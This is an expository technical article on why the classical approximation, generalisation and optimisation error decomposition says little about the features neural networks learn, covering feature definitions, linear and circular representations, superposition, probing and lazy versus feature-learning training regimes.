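# Analysing the features neural networks learn, beyond classical error decomposition

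## What the classical error decomposition measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks label photographs, predict how proteins fold and write text. Learning theorists, who study the mathematics of fitting functions to data, try to determine how accurate such a function will be on new inputs. They classically split its error into approximation error, generalisation error and optimisation error.

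A network computes many intermediate quantities between input and output, and some of them track recognisable properties of the input, such as an edge in a picture or the language of a sentence. A feature is a property that a network represents internally in this way. Researchers in learning theory and interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally) try to define, extract and test features. The three error terms give them very little help because of how the terms are defined.

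### Networks and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2025) define in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* as a function σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. For each input, a hidden layer produces a vector of numbers, its activation. Weights and biases (together, the parameters) stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

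Training needs examples and a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For numerical targets, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and target; for classification, it can be the number of mistakes. Gradient descent starts from random parameters, then repeatedly computes how the average loss would change with each parameter and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent uses only a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation.

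A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. In a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output.

### Deriving the three-term bound

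Suppose training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The risk R(f) of a function f is its expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk L(f) is its average loss on the training examples. Anyone deploying the model cares about its risk, but the distribution is unknown, so training uses L instead. The Bayes risk B is the lowest risk possible for any function, and it is above zero when the labels are noisy.

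Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, bound the excess risk R(f) − B of a trained network f. Take the class of all functions that the architecture can compute, and let g be the member of that class with the lowest risk. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

R(f) − B = (R(f) − L(f)) + (L(f) − L(g)) + (L(g) − R(g)) + (R(g) − B).

Each bracket then has a simple limit:

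- R(f) − L(f) is the gap between risk and training loss for the trained network. It cannot exceed the largest such gap, in absolute value, over the whole class, and this largest gap is the uniform generalisation error.
- L(f) − L(g) compares two training losses. Since g does no better on the sample than the lowest training loss in the class, the difference is at most the amount by which f misses that lowest loss. That amount is the optimisation error.
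- L(g) − R(g) is again a gap between training loss and risk, so the uniform generalisation error covers it too.
- R(g) − B is the approximation error: the price of using this architecture when the best function may lie outside it.

The excess risk is at most the sum of the optimisation error, twice the uniform generalisation error, and the approximation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), is based on the same bound and calls the generalisation part "statistical error".

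### What theorists have proved about each term

Approximation is the part that theory explains best. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region as closely as one likes, given enough neurons and almost any activation function that is not a polynomial. It is harder to establish how quickly the error falls as the network grows. Yarotsky, in a result that Jiao and colleagues describe, showed that ReLU networks with n parameters can approximate a function with s bounded derivatives in d input dimensions to within roughly n^(−s/d). At this rate, the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with d. Small greyscale images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For functions about which one knows only a limit on their steepness, Berner and colleagues estimate that a worst-case error of ε requires on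 the order of ε^(−784) parameters, or roughly 10^784 for an error of 0.1. Real networks need only millions, presumably because real tasks have structure that the worst case lacks.

The standard convergence guarantee for optimisation assumes that the training loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which is generally not true of neural networks. With a convex loss and under standard conditions, K steps of stochastic gradient descent bring the expected loss to within 1/√K of the minimum. Berner and colleagues show how convexity fails using a network of two ReLU neurons that computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). Swapping the neurons changes the parameters but not the function, yet the parameter setting halfway between the two versions computes the constant zero. On a sample of two points that both versions fit perfectly, the halfway setting has a loss of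 1/2, so the loss rises between two equally good solutions. Minimising a non-convex function is in general NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

Generalisation bounds come from counting the functions in a class. A small class has few chances to fit the sample by luck, so training loss and risk must stay close for all its members. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces this count. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers of fixed depth with P parameters and piecewise polynomial activation functions such as ReLU, the resulting bound on the gap between training loss and risk scales as √(P log P / m), where m is the number of examples. These bounds have the advantage of holding for any data distribution, but they are useful only if the sample is large compared with the number of parameters, which is usually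 not the case in deep learning.

Berner and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with about 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small colour photographs until the training error reached zero. With those values for P and m, √(P log P / m) is about 21, before any constant, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The networks nevertheless came close to the best test accuracy of the time. When the team replaced the true labels with random ones, the same architecture and training scheme again reached zero training error, with only slightly more training time.

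A network trained on random labels can do no better than chance on new images. It belongs to the same class of functions as the network trained on true labels, and both have zero training error, so a bound over the whole class cannot explain why only one generalizes. Theorists have since found sharper bounds, for instance by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number, but these still apply to a whole class of functions, though a smaller one.

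### Different features with identical errors

R(f) and L(f) each assign a number to a function f, and the generalisation term takes a maximum over a class of functions. Hidden layers therefore affect these terms only through the function they help to compute, and many settings of the parameters compute the same function. Berner and colleagues point to the extreme case in which every weight in the last layer is zero, so the output is constant whatever the earlier layers do. All three error terms would be the same whether those layers detected cats accurately or produced noise.

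A less degenerate case is the sum x₁ + x₂. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and leave out the nonlinearity for simplicity. One version has hidden units equal to x₁ and x₂ and adds them. Another has hidden units equal to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The output is x₁ + x₂ for every possible input, so no sample and no choice of distribution can produce a difference in error. (With ReLU units and inputs between 0 and 1 the example still works, if the unit for the difference gets a bias of 1 to keep it from going negative.)

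The two networks are quite different inside. Deleting the second hidden unit makes the version built on x₁ and x₂ output x₁ alone, but doesn't change the other's output. Anyone who wants to find where the network stores x₁, or to predict what an edit will do, needs to know which version they have.

Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights during training, and this does distinguish the two versions. The sum is 4 for the version with x₁ and x₂ and 5 for the other, so training may well favour one set of hidden units over another. But the penalty is part of the training objective and not the risk, and it measures how large the weights are, regardless of what the hidden units represent.

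In the other example, the two functions differ, but not on the training data. Let the label be +1 or −1, and suppose that in the training distribution both x₁ and x₂ always equal the label. For instance, x₁ could represent the shape of an animal in a photograph and x₂ the background it usually appears against. A model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ both have zero risk and fit the sample equally well. If the same architecture can express both, every term of the bound is the same for the two models.

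Suppose three models that all scored perfectly on the original data are now used where x₂ is wrong on 30% of inputs and x₁ is still always right. The model that uses only x₁ makes no mistakes, and the model that uses only x₂ fails on 30% of inputs. The third model uses the sign of x₁ + x₂, so x₁ and x₂ cancel whenever they disagree. If it answers +1 for ties and the labels are balanced among the affected inputs, it fails about 15% of the time.

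The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks the derivation's assumption that new examples come from the training distribution. A careful tester could also tell these models apart without examining their internals, by trying inputs on which x₁ and x₂ disagree. This is easy with two input variables, but with a photograph the tester has to guess which of a huge number of properties to vary. A reliable list of the features the model uses would make that guess much better. No such test can distinguish the two versions of the sum, because their outputs never differ.

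### What a theory should explain

Berner and colleagues list seven questions that classical theory struggles to answer, including which features of the data deep architectures learn. They call studying features a "data-aware approach", which falls outside a theory formulated in terms of the three errors. The main obstacle they see is that nobody knows the data distribution for practical problems, though researchers do have partial knowledge. For example, an image classifier should probably give the same answer when the picture shifts, rotates or deforms slightly, so one can ask under what conditions a trained network has those invariances.

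Dependence on the data is only part of the reason. More knowledge of the data would help in the animal example, where the trouble comes from two properties that happen to coincide. Even complete knowledge of the distribution would not help with the sum, because the two networks compute the same function and therefore have the same risk. A theory of features has to account for both the data and the network's internals.

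Most older error analyses assume that training finds the lowest possible training loss. The survey by Jiao and colleagues presents "complete" analyses, which bound all three error terms together for a network trained by a specific algorithm. In the main regression result, the network is a weighted sum of many small sub-networks, trained by projected gradient descent, which pulls the parameters back whenever they leave an allowed region. For n examples and a target of smoothness β in d dimensions, the expected squared error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The best possible exponent is twice as large. The survey also cites a result for logistic networks that comes close to the best possible exponent using plain gradient descent, without the projection.

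The regression proof requires so many randomly initialised sub-networks (their number grows faster than any power of n) that, for each sub-network a good solution needs, some random one starts out close to it. Gradient descent then mostly has to find the right weights for the sum, which is a convex problem. The parameters inside the sub-networks may also move, but only within a distance of 1 from where they started, and the proof treats this movement as a source of error to keep small. The useful features are therefore present from the start because there are so many sub-networks. This is close in spirit to lazy training, in which the output changes but the internal features stay almost as they were at initialisation. The proof gives a guarantee for a trained network, but we learn almost nothing from it about networks that build new features during training.

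The survey also covers representation learning, which trains an encoder, a network whose output vector serves as input for later tasks. In an analysis by Duan and colleagues, the encoder learns from pairs of inputs marked as similar or dissimilar, and a second network, the head, then learns the task from a smaller labelled sample. The theorem bounds the risk of the two networks combined. Given enough pairs, the size of the labelled sample limits the bound, which shrinks as that sample grows, at a rate that depends on how smooth the ideal head is and how many coordinates the encoder's output has. Like the survey's other convergence results on representation learning, the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

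But the encoder's objective depends only on inner products between encoded inputs, which do not change if all the encoded vectors are rotated or reflected together. Up to a constant factor, (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) is a reflection of (x₁, x₂), so, as with the two versions of the sum, an encoder with either pair of coordinates would do equally well. The objectives of the other two representation-learning methods in the survey have the same symmetry. Theorems of this kind can guarantee that the representation as a whole contains useful information, but they do not determine what any single coordinate means.

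For language models, Jiao and colleagues again bound an error in outputs: the error in the probability of a response is at most the pretraining error plus a term for how ambiguous the prompt is about which task it sets. One step of the proof removes the approximation error by using a transformer whose width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length plus one. Even for texts of ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a width of around 10^51. This is acceptable in a proof, but it doesn't describe how real models store what they have learned. The survey lists residual networks, attention-based networks and the popular Adam optimiser among the areas that still need complete analyses.

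In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious programme, a theory that would cover the training process, hidden representations, final weights and performance together. They propose to call it "learning mechanics". They argue that classical theory excels at simple, convex models with few parameters, while neural networks are complex, non-convex and heavily parameterised, and learn better than classical guarantees can explain. In their view, even the old questions about performance can't be answered without first understanding how training and the structure of the data shape what a network represents. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour, checked by experiment, to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

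Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different random starts, architectures and even kinds of data (images or text) often learn similar internal representations, and that the similarity tends to grow with size and performance. If that holds up, features are regular enough for a theory to predict. But they also note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

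The paper argues that such a theory is on its way but does not present a complete one. It says its mechanics will probably be too low-level to settle questions of meaning alone, and it looks to interpretability research for that part, though it describes that field as still largely qualitative. It also lists the formal definition of a learned feature as an open problem. It reports general agreement only on a minimal condition for feature learning, which is that the hidden activations for a given input must change from their values at initialisation.

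## Defining a feature before looking for one

An analyst who knows that training changed the hidden activations still has to decide what to look for in them. Two researchers can examine the same layer and disagree about whether it has a feature for "Monday" only because one is looking for a neuron and the other for a point on a ring.

### Six objects that share a name

Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for whatever carries that property inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls these the content sense and the vehicle sense. "Written in French" is a content, while a neuron or a direction in activation space is a vehicle. The simplest convention is to use "feature" for the content and "feature direction" for a vehicle that is a direction. The units of an extraction tool are called latents, and they are only estimates of features.

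The content sense still needs narrowing, because any function of the input is a property of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, includes mixtures such as cat + car, which seem less basic than cat and car. The second, any property that humans understand, excludes properties that a network has discovered and people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps AlphaFold predict how proteins fold. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted it was slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because the network under study is usually not large enough.

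In practice, analysts look for one of six objects:

| Object | What counts as finding one | What the choice commits the analyst to |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | A decoder recovers the property from activations on new inputs | Naming the property in advance, but no view on how the network stores it |
| Neuron | One coordinate responds to the property and to little else | The layer's own axes are meaningful |
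| Direction | The projection of activations onto one vector tracks the property's value | Values lie along a line, and different features add up |
| Dictionary element | A tool that rebuilds activations from a few learned vectors uses this vector when the property is present | Activations are sparse sums, and the tool's vectors match the network's |
| Circuit node | Removing a component changes a particular behaviour through its links to other components | One behaviour, one set of prompts and one way of removing things |
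| Curved or multi-dimensional set | Activations for different values form a shape whose layout matches those values | Positions or distances on the shape mean something |

Evidence for a dictionary element or a circuit node is easy to overrate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a sparse autoencoder (the usual dictionary tool) finds a set of vectors that reconstructs its training data well, but other sets might do equally well. Removing a circuit can change a model's behaviour on the tested prompts even if other removals would also change it.

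Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a representation and leave experiments to determine its meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires that the structure correspond to a concept and that strengthening or suppressing it change behaviour associated with that concept. A direction that nobody has intervened on therefore counts as a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but is only a candidate under the stricter one. Learning theorists use the word differently. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), they define feature learning as change in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the output's gradients with respect to the weights. This definition is precise but gives no list of properties.

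Neurons are a natural unit only in some layers. In the residual stream, one can change the coordinates and keep roughly the same function, as with the two versions of the sum x₁ + x₂. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately makes the axes special, so features are more likely to line up with neurons. Still, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated properties. In late 2026, researchers were still disputing how much one can learn from single neurons.

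### The additive model

Most work on features starts from one equation for the activation vector h:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and wᵢ is its feature direction, a vector that is the same for every input. The values can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from values to activations is linear. According to the linear representation hypothesis, activations in real networks approximately have this form for properties that people can name. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" contributes [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" contributes [0.6, 1.8], the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

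There are good reasons to expect networks to store features roughly linearly. Elhage and colleagues note that networks do most of their computation with linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen. In larger language models, linear methods recover the latitude and longitude of places and the truth of statements. Strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge.

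These results don't generalise as well as their fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. In two language models, the relation between country and capital was linear but the relation between company and chief executive was not, apparently because companies and their chief executives occur together less often in the training text. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

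Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the name "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, and they doubt that all of these mean the same thing by it. The strong version holds that every feature is a direction, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak version holds only that some features are directions. This is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a feature that fails the test is not one of those meant. Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the data, then testing whether a linear map predicts the feature from the activations to within a stated error. An intervention is still needed to find out whether the network uses the feature.

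Word order causes a different difficulty because addition ignores it. A plain sum of word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same activation. Separate features for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object would distinguish the two, but this approach would require a huge number of features. McCoy and colleagues instead combine each word's vector with a vector for its role, then add up the combinations. In tests on seven language models, vectors built this way could replace the models' own with little change in behaviour. When they edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the object, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The representation is still a sum, but each term has a word part and a role part, a structure that a flat list of directions would miss.

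### Circles and curves

The days of the week form a cycle, which a straight line cannot represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days, and also the months, in order around a circle. Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together in two dimensions, so the team counted a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation and shift could split it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, and dog breeds fail because a dog is normally of only one breed. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic.

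Engels and colleagues consider the circles linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a small linear subspace, though not a one-dimensional one. The additive model still holds if each fixed wᵢ is replaced by a vector that varies with the input within its own subspace. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) builds on this by defining a feature as a set of values with distances between them. A feature that is either present or absent has a single value, years form an interval, and hues form a loop. In GPT-2, activations for the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect calendar order (rank correlation above 0.99).

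The curve also bends through more dimensions than a timeline needs. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions make more functions easy to compute. If a value z is represented along a straight line, a linear map can compute only functions of the form az + b. If the curve also has a coordinate proportional to z², a linear map can compute any quadratic function of z.

But a smooth curve can be drawn through seven points even if the positions between them mean nothing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. If the arc from Wednesday to Thursday represented the passing of time, moving an activation along it should change the model's predicted departure time for a Wednesday train. Moving it halfway changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate early–late direction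 changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a ring. Weekdays are discrete, however, so the result may not apply to something continuous like colour.

Circles can even appear without any cyclic computation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text. Neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones, and the network's directions for the twelve months formed a circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98% of the variance in the month features, so this circle is just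 an arrangement of twelve ordinary directions.

The same team trained another network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. No numbers co-occurred more than others in this task, and the circle came from the sines and cosines of angles, which were linearly readable. Accuracy stayed at 94% when the team kept only the dimensions holding these values, and fell to 3% when they removed those dimensions. A ring on a plot may therefore still fit the additive model, since its points could be separate features or values of a few continuous ones.

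### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have neurons, a strategy they called superposition. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

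Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a more exact definition from Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Overlap.** Each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability.** A single decoder reads every feature in the set from the activations with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

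Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer has more features than dimensions, but the definition doesn't require more features than dimensions. Two overlapping directions in a layer with a thousand dimensions qualify if a decoder can read both values.

Neither condition refers to neurons, and rotating a layer's feature directions shows why. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores f₁ ("mentions a dog") in one and f₂ ("written in French") in the other. Rotating both directions by 45° turns them into (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, so the neurons now hold (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 (plus a bias under ReLU, as before). Both neurons now respond to both properties and look polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still orthogonal: their inner product is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, and projecting h onto (1, 1)/√2 returns exactly f₁.

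Polysemantic neurons show that features are not aligned with the neuron axes, but not that there are more features than neurons. The right rotation can correct the misalignment, but no rotation can give each of several overlapping features its own neuron. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If rotated copies count as the same, we can still talk about the angles between directions, but not about what a particular neuron means.

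### Two codes small enough to check by hand

Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. This number is 1 when only f₁ is active, −1 when only f₂ is active, and 0 when neither or both are.

The best linear prediction of f₁ is p + h/2. It is wrong by about a half whenever exactly one feature is active (for small p), and since f₂ contributes as much variance to h as f₁ does, its R² is exactly 1/2 whatever the value of p. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the variance of f₁, which is p(1 − p), gives

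R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are in superposition, but only a nonlinear decoder can meet that tolerance. Sharing the dimension also gives a lower total squared error than storing f₁ alone. Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as zero gives an error of p = 0.05, while the shared code with its ReLU decoder gives 2p² = 0.005.

In the other example, three features with non-negative values have directions in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the projections of h onto the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative projections to zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly. If two features are active with value t, the decoder returns t/2 for each of them. If all three are active with value t, their vectors cancel and h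 = 0, as it does when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish those two cases.

These codes matter for probes, the small models that researchers train to read a named property from activations. Most probes are linear. A linear regression on h = f₁ − f₂ misses half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low score does not show that the feature is absent. (A linear classifier would do better here because it applies a threshold, which is itself nonlinear. The rule "f₁ is active if h > 1/2" fails only when both features are active.)

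A probe can also fail because researchers chose the wrong property to look for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Linear probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent were 99% accurate, even though either label can be worked out from the other if you know whose turn it is.

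A much more powerful probe might learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the network. Some researchers choose linear probes to prevent this. A failed linear probe shows only that the property cannot be read linearly from that layer on those inputs.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network, so they built one. Each input x was a list of n artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. They trained the network to compress x into m numbers, h = Wx, and rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss weighted some features more heavily than others. The columns of W are the feature directions, so the team could inspect them directly after training.

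With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were:

- When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, each pair sharing a dimension in the same way as h = f₁ − f₂.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

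A version without the final ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, regardless of sparsity.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains why a network with a ReLU benefits from superposition. When features are independent and rarely active, the benefit of storing one more is proportional to the chance that it is active, while the harm is proportional to the chance that it and the feature it shares space with are active together. When the first chance is small, the second is far smaller, so storing features without superposition is never optimal in this setting.

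Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and most of their artificial features were independent of one another, unlike words in a text. In their 2022 account, overlap between features is mostly noise that the ReLU has to filter out. The word-compressing network of Prieto and colleagues shows that overlap can help when features are correlated, as they are in real text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so a direction for one that partly points along the other improves the reconstruction of both. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the surrounding words than without them.

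Filtering still occurred, though. In a version with 800 dimensions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at a threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder, so linear regression alone would have missed most of the words the network had stored.

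## Checking whether training changed the features

A feature found in a trained network may have existed before training. In the regression proof, for example, the network contains many random sub-networks, and training mostly has to find the right weighted sum of existing features. Freezing the hidden layers and training only the last one deliberately limits training to this task. A network can end up doing much the same thing even when all its weights are trainable.

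### Training as regression on fixed features

Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters at the start. If training moves the parameters only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. These rates can depend on x in complicated ways, but initialisation fixes that dependence. Each rate acts as a feature, in the loose sense of any function of the input, and training only chooses its coefficient. With squared error, this is linear regression, which is a convex problem for any architecture.

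The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

One small step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the output at x by −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where η is the step size, K is the neural tangent kernel and the sum runs over the training examples. The error on xᵢ therefore changes the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ), which measures how similar the two inputs are. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a function that stays fixed throughout training. That function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, not on the training data.

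Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named it lazy training when a model follows its linear approximation throughout training. The alternative is feature learning, also called the rich regime.

### A model with one weight

In the model f(x) = a(w² − 1)x, a is a fixed output scale, w starts at 1 and the target is x. The output starts at zero for any a, and the fit is perfect when a(w² − 1) = 1, so w ends at √(1 + 1/a). The gradient with respect to w is 2awx, so the kernel, which is the product of the gradients at x and x′, is 4a²w²xx′. Since w² grows from 1 to 1 + 1/a, training multiplies the kernel by 1 + 1/a.

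| | a = 30 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final w | 1.017 (up 1.7%) | 3.32 |
| Final kernel, relative to its start | 1.033 (up 3.3%) | 11 |
| Final w according to the linear approximation | 1.017 | 6 |
| True output at that w (target: x) | 1.008x | 3.5x |

The model fits the data exactly with both a = 30 and a = 0.1. With a = 30, w only has to change slightly, and w² is nearly linear over that small range, but with a = 0.1, w has to change so much that the linear approximation is useless.

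Chizat and colleagues give a general test for lazy training with squared-error loss. It multiplies the initial error by the size of the model's second derivative and divides by the square of its first derivative. Training is lazy if the result is far below 1. In the one-weight model, the result is 2a/(2a)² = 1/(2a), which is 0.017 for a = 30 and 5 for a = 0.1. Multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large constant makes the result small, provided the output starts near zero, so lazy training can also occur in small networks and in models that aren't neural networks.

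### Output scale and where the neurons point

In a student–teacher experiment, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), so the experimenter knows which features there are to find. Simon and colleagues used a teacher with three ReLU neurons and a student with 200. The inputs had two dimensions, so each neuron's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The runs differed only in the number multiplying the student's output. When it was 0.1, the arrows grew and rotated into clusters along the teacher's three directions. When it was 30, the arrows hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

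This experiment reproduced one by Chizat and colleagues, who had set the scale through the size of the initial weights. (In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the initial weights has the same effect as multiplying the output by four.) Their small-scale and large-scale students both reached almost zero training loss on 15 examples, so the training loss could not be used to tell which one had found the teacher's neurons. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples, the test loss did differ, rising with the scale until it levelled off at the value for the linearised model.

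The same team then tested CIFAR-10 photographs. A widened version of VGG-11, a standard image classifier, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when a huge output multiplier forced it to be lazy. Feature learning can't be credited with the whole 28-point gap, because the lazy network reached only 61.0% on its own training images. Its regression problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent could not fit them. A separate method built on fixed random features scored 84.2%, so fixed features can evidently do much better than this lazy network did.

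### Why width matters

Suppose a network's output is the sum of n hidden activations multiplied by 1/√n, a common choice that keeps the initial output at a reasonable size. If each activation shifts by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, it contributes 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, so all n together change the output by about 1. At a width of 10,000, that is a shift of around 1% in each activation. With a multiplier of 1/n, shifts that small would change the output by only about 1/√n. To change it by about 1, the activations would have to shift by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

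Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analysed a family of schemes for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. They proved that if training neither blows up nor stalls, the infinite-width network either learns features in its last hidden layer or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with width. PyTorch's default scheme has a kernel limit because its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep the outputs from exploding. Yang and Hu's own scheme, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), rescales the layers so that each one changes as much as it can without instability, and the network does learn features in the limit.

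At finite width, the divide between lazy and rich training is gradual. Karkada's (2024) tutorial, *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes a richness scale r from 0 in the kernel regime to 1/2 in μP, with the relative change in a hidden layer scaling as n^(r − 1/2), where n is the width. Ignoring constants, a width of 10,000 gives a change of 1% at r = 0 and 10% at r = 1/4, while at r = 1/2 the change doesn't depend on width. Networks with r below 1/2 all become lazy only in the infinite-width limit. Karkada also found that a convolutional network with PyTorch's default initialisation trained stably at moderate widths and learning rates, and suggests that such networks may behave much like μP ones. The infinite-width theorem therefore can't settle whether a particular network was lazy, so this has to be measured.

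### Measurements and how they mislead

The easiest measurement is how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. A small value is hard to interpret in a wide network, because tiny weight changes add up to a large change in output. Even when the weights move a lot, the movement may be entirely in the last layer, which leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

Learning theorists use kernel change as their criterion for feature learning, but the kernel can change when the features do not. The one-weight model has a single feature, x, at either scale, and the elevenfold growth of its kernel is only a change in size. A measure that compares only the kernel's pattern, such as the cosine between the kernel matrices before and after training, would show no change. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) splits the kernel of a two-layer linear network into a term for the similarity of hidden activations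 and a term that depends on the output weights and the raw inputs. The second term can change while the hidden layer does not. Hidden activations can also change while the kernel stays constant, as in a linear network Yang and Hu mention, which has one hidden layer and trains only the first layer. The kernel is constant because the output is linear in the trained weights.

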